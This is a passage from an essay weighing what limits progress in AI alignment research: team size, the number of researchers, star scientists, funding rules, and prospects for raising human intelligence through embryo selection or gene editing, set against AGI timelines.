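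Experience might help people judge which new ideas will hold up. That would matter a lot for alignment. Famous scientists may also attract citations and funding that keep people reading their papers. Sam Arts, an economist in Leuven, warned that a paper can continue to be cited without its ideas having lasting influence.

### What the number of authors cannot show

Researchers choose their teams to suit their problems. One person can write a review article or a theoretical paper, but running a particle detector takes a team, so comparing all large teams with all small ones partly compares different kinds of science. Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing papers by the same author and adjusting for subject, and nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained. But the same physicist may write down a speculative idea alone and join 500 colleagues to measure a known quantity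 more precisely. Doing that measurement in a group of three would not make it disruptive.

The number of authors is also a poor measure of how much work went into a paper. Suppose a funder has five researchers who could write either one paper together or one paper each. On Wu and colleagues' figures, each solo paper is as likely to be highly cited as the joint one, so working separately would be five times as productive if everyone spent the same amount of time on every paper. But people in large teams often work on several papers at once, and some contribute a week to each. The studies therefore don't show which team size gets the most from a given budget, which is what a funder looking for a bottleneck needs to know.

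The comparisons also leave out failures, both projects that never led to a paper and papers that were never cited. Huang and Xie found that 39% of single-author papers are never cited, compared with 18% of papers by teams of five. If those rates apply to Wu and colleagues' data, solo authors' 72% advantage in producing highly disruptive papers falls to about 28% once uncited papers are included. Some uncited pieces are editorials and notices that nobody expected to change a field, so the true figure is probably between the two.

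The databases also don't record how able anyone is. A paper with two authors may have more exceptional scientists behind it than a paper with ten. If very able people find it easier to raise money and attract colleagues, they will end up in larger teams, and the effect of their ability will look like an effect of team size. This could explain some of the difference between Nobel papers and ordinary ones.

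A Nobel Prize in science goes to at most three people, however many wrote the paper. The author list doesn't show who had the idea. Balazs Aczel, a researcher in Budapest, told 王 that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper for strategic reasons. The senior scientist would then look more original in the data than they are, and the young scientist's team would look larger than it was.

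Zheng and Hou tried to separate the effect of individuals from that of team size. They report that papers with exceptional authors have disruption scores 561% higher than others. But they identify exceptional authors partly by a record of disruptive work, which is different from ability, so this is not strong evidence for the importance of peak ability. The absolute difference may also be tiny, since a 561% increase would raise a score of 0.001 only to about 0.007.

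They also claim that "synergy" accounts for 75 to 85% of the relationship between team size and disruption. But they infer synergy from how common each team size is in a field, so every five-person chemistry team gets the same value, regardless of how well its members work together.

Even if small teams do disrupt more, the field doesn't need fewer researchers. A funder could put 900 people into 300 teams of three and let them pursue different ideas. Whether this would produce more disruptive work may depend on how the funder chooses the projects. Wu and colleagues found that, in papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from any of several large government agencies, small teams were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. Perhaps reviewers preferred safe proposals, applicants wrote what they thought reviewers wanted, or teams felt bound to the plans they had promised.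 In any of these cases, funding small teams would not be enough unless the funder also let them change their plans.

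## What happened when fields gained, lost or reorganised researchers

The researchers in studies of team size chose their own colleagues, but sometimes a war, a death or a political collapse changes who works together. When Nazi Germany dismissed its Jewish professors, some science departments lost several people and others lost none, for reasons that had little to do with how well their research was going. Economists call such an event a natural experiment.

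Studies of these events usually compare changes in two groups. For example, departments that lost people might go from ten papers a year to eight, while an equal number of other departments go from ten to eleven. If output in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the event reduced each affected department's output by three papers a year. This estimate is wrong if the groups were already on different paths, or if the event also affected the comparison group. If the other departments published an extra paper only because they took on students who would have gone to the affected ones, the net loss was one paper a year per pair of departments, not three.

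### More researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence on the number of researchers is a long-term trend, not a natural experiment. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

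Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy adds supporting evidence from other papers. Böing and Hünermund later extended the result beyond the United States, according to the blog Nintil.

Bloom and colleagues calculated the figure of 18 by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, not by counting researchers, so a company that bought a more expensive machine would appear to have hired more of them. Critics also question the use of a constant growth rate as the standard. Doubling the transistors on Intel's first microprocessor meant adding about 2,300, while doubling a chip with ten billion means adding ten billion. If we count transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues use total factor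 productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, which also changes with recessions and regulation. Progress can continue even when research productivity falls. Chip makers kept up the pace for decades by spending more on research.

Part of the fall may also come from duplication. When more people work on the same questions at the same time, more of them find the same answers. Economists often represent this by making the speed of progress proportional to

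N^λ,

where N is the number of researchers and λ is the duplication exponent. (In Jones's growth formula, λ is 1 − σ.) If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anyone else's work and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the speed by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so progress is 41% faster.

| λ | Gain in speed from doubling researchers | Researchers needed to double the speed | Chip progress today with the original researchers |
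|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 times as many | 6% of the actual rate |
| 0.75 | 68% | 2.5 times as many | 11% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4 times as many | 24% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 16 times as many | 49% |

The last column assumes that 18 times as many researchers were just enough to keep chips improving at the old rate. Without that growth in researchers, progress would have nearly stalled if λ is 1, but would have continued at about half the speed if λ is 0.25. The trend alone is consistent with either value, because duplicated work and harder-to-find ideas would both increase the number of researchers needed. λ could be above 1 for a while if researchers build on each other's finished stages, as in the second Lorge–Solomon model.

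Nobody has measured λ for alignment. If λ is 0.5 and today's researchers would need 20 years to solve the problem, twice as many would need about 14 years and four times as many would need ten.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly added very able people to American mathematics. For decades, Soviet authorities had opened scientists' letters and required special permission to publish abroad, so mathematicians in the two countries developed different specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. Afterwards, more than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Those 336 averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and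 2008, compared with about seven for the Americans already there.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) calculated the correlation between the mix of fields each of 29,392 American mathematicians had worked in and the Soviet mix. After 1992, mathematicians whose mix matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year relative to those whose mix was unrelated. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American mathematician's output.

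A loss of a third is an extreme case, though, because hardly anyone's work matched perfectly. Among Americans who supervised doctorates, the average correlation was only 0.09, which would mean a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%, over the 17 years.

Younger mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, a perfect match with the Soviets' work roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing after 1992, relative to people with no overlap. Established researchers were affected too. The quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' wrote about 18% fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited tenth for their year. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided a similar decline, but they did not increase their output of highly cited work.

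American mathematicians became less productive after brilliant Soviet colleagues arrived, mainly, Borjas and Doran argue, because the number of research posts barely changed. Departments that awarded doctorates in mathematics had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell in the 82 best departments. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, but all refused. Some Americans moved to weaker universities, where they may have had more teaching and fewer contacts, and others left for jobs such as trading on Wall Street.

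Journal space and readers' attention were also limited. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis in 26 countries. Losses tended to be larger in countries that received more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians published more often in journals they shared with the rest of the world.

The newcomers brought useful knowledge. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Soviet mathematicians had already done much work on such problems, and he expected to solve his problem with one of them, Nicolai Reshetikhin. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

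The comparison between fields cannot show whether American mathematics gained overall, so Borjas and Doran also forecast how many papers Americans would have published without the émigrés. For 1992 to 1999, the forecast was 9,482 papers a year. Americans published 8,875 and the émigrés added 371, so the total was about 2.5% below the forecast. Over the whole period from 1992 to 2008, the total was 3.8% above a second forecast. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence the émigrés greatly increased the country's output.

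That conclusion is fair, but the longer forecast doesn't show that the émigrés added nothing either. Its margin of error runs from roughly −0.6% to +8%, and the émigrés' own papers amounted to 5.7% of the expected total, so the figures are compatible with both complete displacement and none. They also can't determine λ. Adjusted for their citations, the émigrés added about 2.7% to the supply of mathematicians, which would raise output by 2.7% if λ were 1 and by 1.3% if it were 0.5, and both increases are well inside the margin.

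The forecasts may also be off by more than their margin of error. The model predicted that the Americans whose work overlapped least with the Soviets' would publish 901 papers a year in the 1990s, but they published 1,253, or 39% more. If it was that wrong about people whom the Soviets barely affected, it may also be wrong about the rest. The comparison between fields is more reliable. Its main weakness is that Soviet-style fields might have declined for another reason, such as a loss of funding after the Cold War. Borjas and Doran allowed every field to follow its own trend and still found the losses. The comparison could also understate the losses if universities paid for émigrés by cutting posts in other fields, because the comparison group would have suffered too.

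A funder who brings experts into alignment research could avoid some of this by paying for new positions, as Jaffe tried to do. Creating new supervisors, or getting people to read more papers, is much harder.

### When a field loses its leading scientists

The scientists whom Nazi Germany dismissed included some of the best in the world. Göttingen alone lost the mathematicians Emmy Noether and Richard Courant and the physicist Max Born. A few years later, Allied bombing destroyed the buildings of some German science departments and spared others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two shocks to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment.

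Departments that lost 10% of their scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research than departments that kept theirs, and their output did not recover in the long run. Losing 10% of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and those departments later recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other good scientists.

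The main threat to this inference is that the dismissals were not random across departments. Jewish scientists worked in some of Germany's strongest departments, which might have lost ground anyway as the country cut itself off and American universities improved. The bombing provides a partial check, because Allied planners presumably did not choose targets based on how good the physics departments were.

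In two earlier papers, which Borjas and Doran summarise, Waldinger found that doctoral students suffered when leading scientists left, but the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. So the departments' losses seem to have come mainly from losing those scientists' own research, and from weaker training and worse recruitment.

Buildings may matter more today than they did in the 1940s, because much of modern science needs specialised equipment. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes research on laboratory fires, floods and explosions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment had a large and lasting fall in output. Alignment researchers who run experiments on large models are probably more like these scientists than like a mathematician who needs a desk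 and a library.

Deaths provide a cleaner test than dismissals. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 academic stars in the life sciences who died early and unexpectedly. It compared their co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who lived. After a star died, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not return to its previous level.

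A decline of this size can add up, since a star often has dozens of co-authors. If 40 people each lose 6.5%, that equals losing 2.6 of them, plus the star's own work. The loss also depended more on working on similar ideas than on working in the same place or being socially close. That could explain why Waldinger found no decline among colleagues, many of whom shared a department with the star but worked on something else.

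Because the deaths were unexpected, the co-authors' work was probably not already declining for the same reason. It is less clear what they lost, since a famous co-author supplies ideas but also helps with grants, hires good assistants and knows journal editors. If they mostly lost help with grants, hiring and publishing, the 5 to 8% decline reflects the famous co-author's influence more than their ability.

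That influence can also keep other people out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) takes its title from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. It compares the small research areas in which 452 eminent life scientists had been active before they died early with similar areas whose leading scientist had not died.

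After a star scientist died, their co-authors published far less in the star's area. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more there, and a disproportionate share of their articles became highly cited. Many of these people were new to the area. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader, and that the leader's allies can make it hard for outsiders to enter the area even after the leader dies.

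Whether an area gains overall depends on how much of its work the co-authors did. Suppose they wrote 20% of its articles and cut their output there by a third. The area would lose 6.7% of its articles, but an 8.6% increase in everyone else's output would add 6.9%, so the total would hardly change, though the ideas might be very different.

The main concern is that part of an area's gain may be another area's loss, since the newcomers were presumably working on something before. A newcomer's article may also be highly cited simply because it was the first on its subject after the old leader's work, rather than because it was better. Life scientists depend on grants that other specialists review, so an established leader may have more power in the life sciences than in mathematics, where anyone who follows a proof can check it.

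These results complicate Colbourn's plan to hire the most famous mathematicians. Stars can attract able people to a field, as they did in Germany, but a few famous newcomers might also come to dominate a field as small as alignment. If they did not know where the real difficulties lie, as Yudkowsky predicts, other researchers might follow them in the wrong direction.

### Funding rules and access to other people's results

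To find out whether institutions matter, researchers need cases in which the rules changed but the people stayed roughly the same. American biomedical research is one such case. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund most scientists for specific projects. Applicants must promise results in advance, review cycles are short, and a failed project counts heavily against renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, picks scientists instead of projects, supports them for longer and tolerates early failure.

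Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared how the work of HHMI investigators and similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists changed. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier records most resembled those of HHMI appointees. In the published version, HHMI investigators wrote about 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also moved into new lines of research and published more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. We would expect all of this if secure funding led people to take more risks.

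The apparent effect may partly reflect HHMI's skill at choosing people. Its committees read proposals, interview candidates and hear from their colleagues, so they may recognise promise that a publication record doesn't show, and weighting by past records can't correct for that. An appointment also brings money and prestige, so even if the effect is real, patience might explain less of it than it seems to. Nintil describes the effect as huge and perhaps too good to be true, and questions whether the model would work for many more scientists, since HHMI supports a narrow elite. Azoulay himself is unsure how well it would scale.

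This uncertainty matters for AI safety, where some people want to fund senior researchers with good judgement and others want to fund hundreds of students. Freedom to fail may be very valuable to researchers who already know which risks are worth taking, but wasted on beginners who need frequent advice.

Researchers also depend on the free exchange of results, which the First World War disrupted. Scientists in Allied countries such as Britain and France lost access to journals from Germany and its allies, and vice versa. After the war the Allies boycotted German and Austrian scientists, and cooperation did not resume properly until the mid-1920s.

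Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on the best recent research from abroad with scientists who had relied on the best research from home. During the First World War, only the first group lost access to much of what it used to read. After 1914, these scientists published less in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

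Schwarz and his co-authors then narrowed the definition of the best research and found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. A small amount of outstanding work therefore seems to help other scientists far more than the rest does. This gives some support to the view that peak ability is the main bottleneck, though the outstanding work helped these scientists only when they could read it.

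Highly prolific scientists had the largest absolute falls in productivity, but this could have happened even if they depended no more on foreign work than others did. If everyone lost 30%, someone who published ten papers would lose three and someone who published two would lose 0.6. The same pattern appears in the multiplied form of the toy model, where ability and coordination each add more to output when the other is higher.

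The main weakness of this comparison is that the war disrupted science in other ways. Armies conscripted young scientists and governments moved chemists into weapons research, and fields that relied on foreign work may have suffered more from these disruptions. Researchers lost letters, visits and conferences as well as journals, so the decline shows the value of contact in general, not just of reading.

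Two differences may explain why losing foreign research did so much harm when the arrival of Soviet research did not clearly raise American output. First, the Soviet mathematicians brought competition for jobs along with their knowledge, which foreign journals do not. Second, American mathematicians had managed without most Soviet research for decades, whereas the scientists of 1914 had built their work around results from abroad and had no time to find substitutes.

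### How far the effects can be compared

The studies measure different things, and each omits something that would matter for total progress.

| What changed | Whose output | Size of the effect | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians arrived | All mathematicians in the United States, 1992–2008 | 3.8% above the forecast, but perhaps zero | What displaced mathematicians achieved elsewhere |
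| A department lost 10% of its scientists | The department | 0.2 SD lower | What the dismissed scientists achieved abroad |
| A star died | Each co-author | 5 to 8% lower | The star's own work, and work by newcomers |
| A star died | Outsiders in the star's area | 8.6% higher | What they would otherwise have worked on |
| HHMI appointed a scientist | The scientist | 39% more papers, 96% more in the top 1% | Scientists who were equally able but not chosen |
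| War cut scientists off from research abroad | Scientists who relied on it | Twice as large a fall for the top 1% of research as for the top 3% | Other damage from the war |

Converting Waldinger's figure of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) into a percentage requires knowing how much output varied across departments. If the SD was half the average department's output, the loss was 10% of that average, in proportion to the people lost. If the SD was as large as the average, the loss was 20%, twice what the headcount would suggest. Only a 20% loss would be evidence that the people Germany dismissed were unusually valuable, or that departments functioned much less well without them.

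Comparing effects within a single study is safer than comparing them across studies because the outcome is the same. The shocks Waldinger studied imply that losing 10% of a department's staff reduced its output about four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. This doesn't show whether money was better spent on staff or facilities, since 10% of each cost different amounts.

The largest percentage in these studies comes from the comparison most open to selection. HHMI chose scientists it expected to do well, whereas the deaths of star scientists involved no such selection, and the effects of those deaths are below 10%. This pattern may be a coincidence, since the events are so different. A scientist who gets years of secure funding has more reason to change course than one who loses one of several collaborators. But the pattern is still a good reason not to use these percentages to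 rank better funding rules above better people.

A funder would also need to know the costs and decide what counts as progress. Suppose that HHMI appointments caused the entire difference in output, and that an appointment costs 1.8 times as much as standard support for the same scientist. The appointment then produces about 23% fewer papers per dollar than standard grants (1.39/1.8), but 9% more papers in the top 1% (1.96/1.8). Standard grants are therefore the better choice if alignment needs many competent results, while HHMI's rules are slightly better if it needs a few outstanding ones. A small error in the cost ratio or the 1.96 estimate would reverse that slight advantage.

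## How far human intelligence could be raised, and how soon

Those studies examined events that moved, funded or removed existing scientists. No enhanced scientist exists yet, so estimates of what enhancement could achieve have to start from genetics. These estimates matter because intelligence could be scarce without being the bottleneck, if nobody can raise it far enough in the time available.

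### Choosing between embryos

Parents can already pay to have embryos ranked by predicted intelligence. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and a few companies will rank them using a polygenic score, a prediction from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. Researchers build such a score by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, tested one on 10,000 white British children. It accounted for almost none of the variation in cognitive ability in infancy, but for 12% by early adulthood.

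Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one with the highest score. If the score explains 12% of the variation in IQ, the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

1.54 × 15 × √0.12 / √2 ≈ 5.7 IQ points.

The best of ten random draws is, on average, 1.54 SDs above the mean, and one SD is 15 points. The correlation between the score and IQ is √0.12, or about 0.346. The calculation divides by √2 because the embryos have the same parents, so their scores have only about half the variance of the whole population's.

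This figure is too high, because a score predicts differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores picked up variants that were merely common in well-off families or ethnic groups. Siblings grow up in the same family, so those variants don't help predict differences between them.

*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* measured the loss in 4,642 pairs of British siblings. The score kept about 88% of its strength, which would reduce 5.7 points to 5.0. But this newer score is more accurate than the one in the example. Its association with ability between siblings was 0.448, after a correction for the short, unreliable intelligence test that the British volunteers took and the inclusion of a second sample of American children. Replacing 0.346 with 0.448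 gives 7.3 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Average gain, 12% score with the sibling discount | Average gain, newer score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 8.1 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10.4 points | 15.4 points |
| 10,000 | 12.4 points | 18.3 points |

The company that sells the newer score has not published exactly how it works, so outsiders can't verify its accuracy. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry. Among African American children, its correlation with ability was 64% as high. If the same were true between siblings, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be about 4.7 points.

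In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a gain of 14 IQ points from embryo selection. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The fair comparison is with an average embryo, which is what parents could expect without the test. The company's white paper puts that gain at about 7 points, while a 2019 study in *Cell* estimated about 3. The formula for the expected gain gives 3 points for a genetic score that explains 3 or 4% of the variation in IQ and 7 points for one that explains the 19% Nucleus claims, so the two estimates differ because they assume scores of different accuracy.

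The advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog can be right even if the average gain is real, because if siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, an accuracy of 0.448 means the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent child only about 65% of the time. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further and concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

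Benson-Tilsen's goal of 7 SDs is 105 IQ points above the mean, and 7.3 points is about 7% of that. If genes account for 70% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of 10,000 embryos with a perfect genetic score would add about 34 points, so even more embryos and a perfect score would not close the gap.

Small gains could still matter if enough people had them. Selecting among ten embryos offers a gain of about half a standard deviation. If a tenth of all children gained that much, and the ablest families used the method as often as everyone else, there would be about 60% more people with IQs above 160. But the additional people would have the kind of ability that some people already have, and IVF accounts for far less than a tenth of births today.

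### Routes to larger gains

One round of selection can only choose among the combinations that two parents produce. To go further, biologists would have to repeat selection or change the DNA directly. Benson-Tilsen has reviewed the options and favours working on cells that will become embryos.

In repeated selection, researchers would make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's genes into eggs and sperm. They would keep the cells with the best genetic scores, combine them, and repeat the process. The gains would accumulate over successive rounds without anyone having to be born in between.

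Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise the *score* by more than 10 SDs for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once someone finds out how to induce meiosis in cells that will keep growing. The gain in IQ would be smaller. He rounds the correlation for a 12% score down to a third, so 10 SDs of score become about 3.3 SDs of IQ, or 50 points. With the newer score, the gain would be 4.5 SDs, or 67 points. Neither gain reaches 7 SDs from an average starting point, though children who would otherwise be 2 SDs above the mean would come close with the newer score.

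He thinks the hardest step, which comes afterwards, is giving the cell the right chemical marks on its DNA. These marks help to control which genes are active, and an embryo develops properly only if it starts with the right ones. Nobody knows how to give them reliably to a cell that has spent months in a dish.

The figures in this table are his guesses, and he heads the summary table in his own review "made-up numbers".

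| Route | Possible gain | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated selection in cells | More than 50 points | Induced meiosis, and a way to restore the chemical marks |
| Editing cells that will become embryos | Similar in principle | A way to make many edits safely, and the same chemical marks |
| Editing genes in adult brains | 30 to 45 points at the most optimistic | A way to reach enough brain cells without damaging their DNA |
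| Linking parts of one brain electronically | Unknown | More than a million connections, compared with fewer than 10,000 in current implants |
| Linking two people's brains | Unknown | Perhaps 100 times fewer connections, but also a reason to think it would help |

Methods that work on adults have the advantage of not requiring a wait for children to grow up. But many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so editing them later would achieve less. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so simply adding more of them would not work. Benson-Tilsen also considers simulating a whole brain on a computer, but rejects it mainly because partial success could produce a dangerous AGI.

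### The "superbabies" projections

*How to Make Superbabies*, the gene-editing essay whose co-author argued that peak ability matters most in alignment, made the bolder claim that 300 edits, and DNA data from a million people who had also taken IQ tests, would be enough to produce someone with a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. Critics on the forum where it appeared disputed its statistics.

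Much of the dispute is about which genetic variants affect IQ and which only predict it. People usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant can predict IQ merely because it sits next to one that affects it. This matters little for choosing embryos, since an embryo with the predictive variant will usually have the causal one too, but editing only the predictive variant would achieve nothing. Statistical methods can estimate which variant is causal, but they are sometimes wrong, and one critic guessed that about two-thirds of the effects would disappear if somebody made the edits. A co-author replied that only about 18% of the genetic influence on intelligence was indirect. That figure seems to cover effects that work through relatives, such as genes that make parents more attentive, so it doesn't show that the method had picked the right variants.

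An editor would also choose the variants that look most powerful, and their estimated effects will be too large on average. Suppose two variants each add 0.5 points, but errors in the data make one look like 0.8 and the other like 0.2. The editor picks the first, expects 0.8 and gets 0.5. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking their estimates towards zero. The critic thought the projection shrank them too little, and still thought so after conceding that the method did more shrinking than they had first realised.

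The co-authors admitted that they had corrected too strongly for the unreliability of the IQ test and made too little allowance for weaker prediction within families. Another critic calculated that these two mistakes had inflated the gains by about half. Yet the revised projection rose from about 50 points for 500 edits to about 85, because the co-authors now assumed a much better score, which they had learned about from an embryo-selection company. If the critic's calculation applies to the original 50 points, correcting the mistakes alone would have lowered the figure to about 34. The increase depends largely on the new score, which the company had not published. One co-author regretted that they had consulted only one statistical geneticist beforehand.

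#### Does adding more variants keep working?

All these projections assume that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far outside the range where anyone has measured them. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130. An average person who gained 85 points would have an IQ of 185. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 60 people alive today score that high, and no data set contains enough of them to test the assumption.

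A commenter explained how adding up the effects of single edits could overstate the total gain. Many variants might all raise the same property of the brain, and most people might have slightly too little of it. In a simple example, the present level is 1 unit below the best one, each edit adds 0.1, and the loss of ability is the square of the distance from the best level. The first edit reduces the loss from 1 to 0.81, a gain of 0.19. Multiplying that by 20 gives a projected gain of 3.8 for 20 edits, but ten edits reach the best level, and the next ten overshoot it and cancel the whole gain. The effects would still look almost perfectly additive in ordinary people, who have only a few more or fewer of these variants than average.

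The co-author replied that additive effects account for nearly everything current scores can predict, and gave the example of Shawn Bradley, a basketball player more than 7 SDs taller than average whose height seems to come from many ordinary variants adding up. The co-author agreed that this was not enough evidence, and the brain is also much more complicated than height.

Evolution gives another reason for doubt. If a simple genetic change made people more intelligent with no drawbacks, natural selection should already have spread it. Benson-Tilsen answers that the drawbacks may no longer matter. A brain that burns more energy was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but most parents today could easily feed a child who had one. This is a good answer for energy use, but it may not be for other drawbacks, such as a higher risk of mental illness.

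### Safety, consent and inequality

A commenter on *New cause area* raised that risk, suggesting that genes for intelligence also make people less sociable or more prone to conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Benson-Tilsen replied that higher IQ is slightly correlated with autism but tends to go with lower rates of other mental conditions, and that parents could select against those risks at the same time. Higher scores also went with better reported health in the British sibling data. These findings are reassuring about modest increases, but they come from people within the normal range, so they are weak evidence about a child 7 SDs above the mean.

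A mistake in editing an embryo would affect every organ and pass to the child's descendants. Mother Jones (2026) compares embryo editing with the treatment of KJ Muldoon, a baby with a fatal liver disorder. In 2025, his doctors repaired one well-understood gene in his liver cells. Raising intelligence would mean changing hundreds of places in the genome of a healthy embryo, most of them poorly understood.

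A genetically enhanced child could not consent to her enhancement. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this and answers that parents could also make her unusually likely to be healthy and sane. That is a reason to expect she would approve, but it does not replace her consent. No child consents to her genes, but an ordinary child is not part of a plan to prevent a catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen therefore insists that nobody should pressure parents by citing the benefit to humanity. If the children are also free from such pressure, many of them will not want to work on alignment. If one in a hundred did, a field of 100 enhanced researchers would require 10,000 births.

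The commenter titotal worried that people who saw others as genetically inferior would mistreat them, as has often happened. If Bulgarians adopted enhancement and Romanians banned it, for example, Bulgarians might come to look down on Romanians. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much and overlap so heavily with everyone else that no clear line would separate the two groups. He also wants the technology to be cheap, legal and widely available, and to appear first in a liberal democracy. The overlap is plausible for gains of 7 points but much less plausible for the 100-point gains he wants.

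Access would be unequal at first. Screening costs a few thousand dollars on top of IVF, and the scores are most accurate for people of European descent. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. Wide access wouldn't remove that pressure and might increase it, since parents who would rather not screen could feel they were putting their child at a disadvantage.

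Another commenter said that removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar a point, with none of these problems. Benson-Tilsen called that a fantastic thing to do if the figure was right, but noted that people can remove the same lead only once. Removing lead also does nothing for the smartest children, most of whom were never badly poisoned.

### Fifteen to twenty-five years

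A person born from an embryo selected now would start work as a researcher in the 2040s or early 2050s, with an IQ only a few points higher because of the selection. Larger gains require technical steps that are still missing. If those take ten years to develop, the first strongly enhanced people will start work between about 2052 and 2062.

Advocates disagree about whether the children would grow up too late to help. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of a dangerous AGI by 2050 at around 20%, according to Mother Jones, but one of the superbabies co-authors thought it would very probably arrive before the children grew up. There will be even less time if AI soon automates AI research, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared.

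In a *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that AGI is coming too soon for this work to help. He concedes that the work will be almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but gives reasons not to be sure that it will. He argues that today's systems got most of their skills by copying what people had written, and are still far behind people at learning from few examples and producing new concepts. He also doesn't expect much from AI that speeds up programming, because he thinks the most important research isn't limited by programming speed. Results from AI research agents can test parts of this argument, and each original result weakens it.

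He also tries to show that the work has value even if AGI probably comes soon. He assumes a fixed chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already, and uses rates of 5% and 10%. The top row of this table adds the annual rate that roughly matches his own estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Chance each year | AGI within 15 years | Within 25 years | Within 40 years | Between years 40 and 50 |
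|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 5% | 54% | 72% | 87% | 5% |
| 10% | 79% | 93% | 99% | 1% |

The last column shows the share of cases in which extra work now saves everyone, assuming it lets enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. That share hardly changes between the first two rows, so the argument does not depend on his unusually long timelines. At 10% a year, the share is still one percentage point, the figure he gave earlier.

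The calculation assumes that AGI is always fatal without enhanced people and never fatal with them. If it is fatal half the time, and enhancement prevents a fifth of those disasters, the 5% in the middle row shrinks to about half a percentage point. A small chance of such an enormous benefit might still justify spending a lot of money, but it doesn't show that intelligence is what limits progress now. In the middle row, AGI arrives within 25 years in nearly three cases out of four, and the outcome in those cases depends on people who have already been born.

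A pause would change those odds, but Benson-Tilsen asks what people would do with one. If they make no progress towards a lasting solution, the danger will be the same when the pause ends. If enhancement is the only such solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Someone who thinks today's researchers could solve alignment with more time will reject the premise that enhancement is the only lasting solution.

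#### Are the adult methods faster?

Benson-Tilsen expects that enhancing adults would also take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He agrees in principle that enhancing adults seems the better choice for getting results soon, and says he would probably join such a project if one existed. After each attempt, researchers would have to wait months or years to see whether a volunteer had really become better at thinking, and would then have one data point. Small gains would be hard to detect because practice also improves scores on intelligence tests, and no animal can substitute for a human in these experiments.

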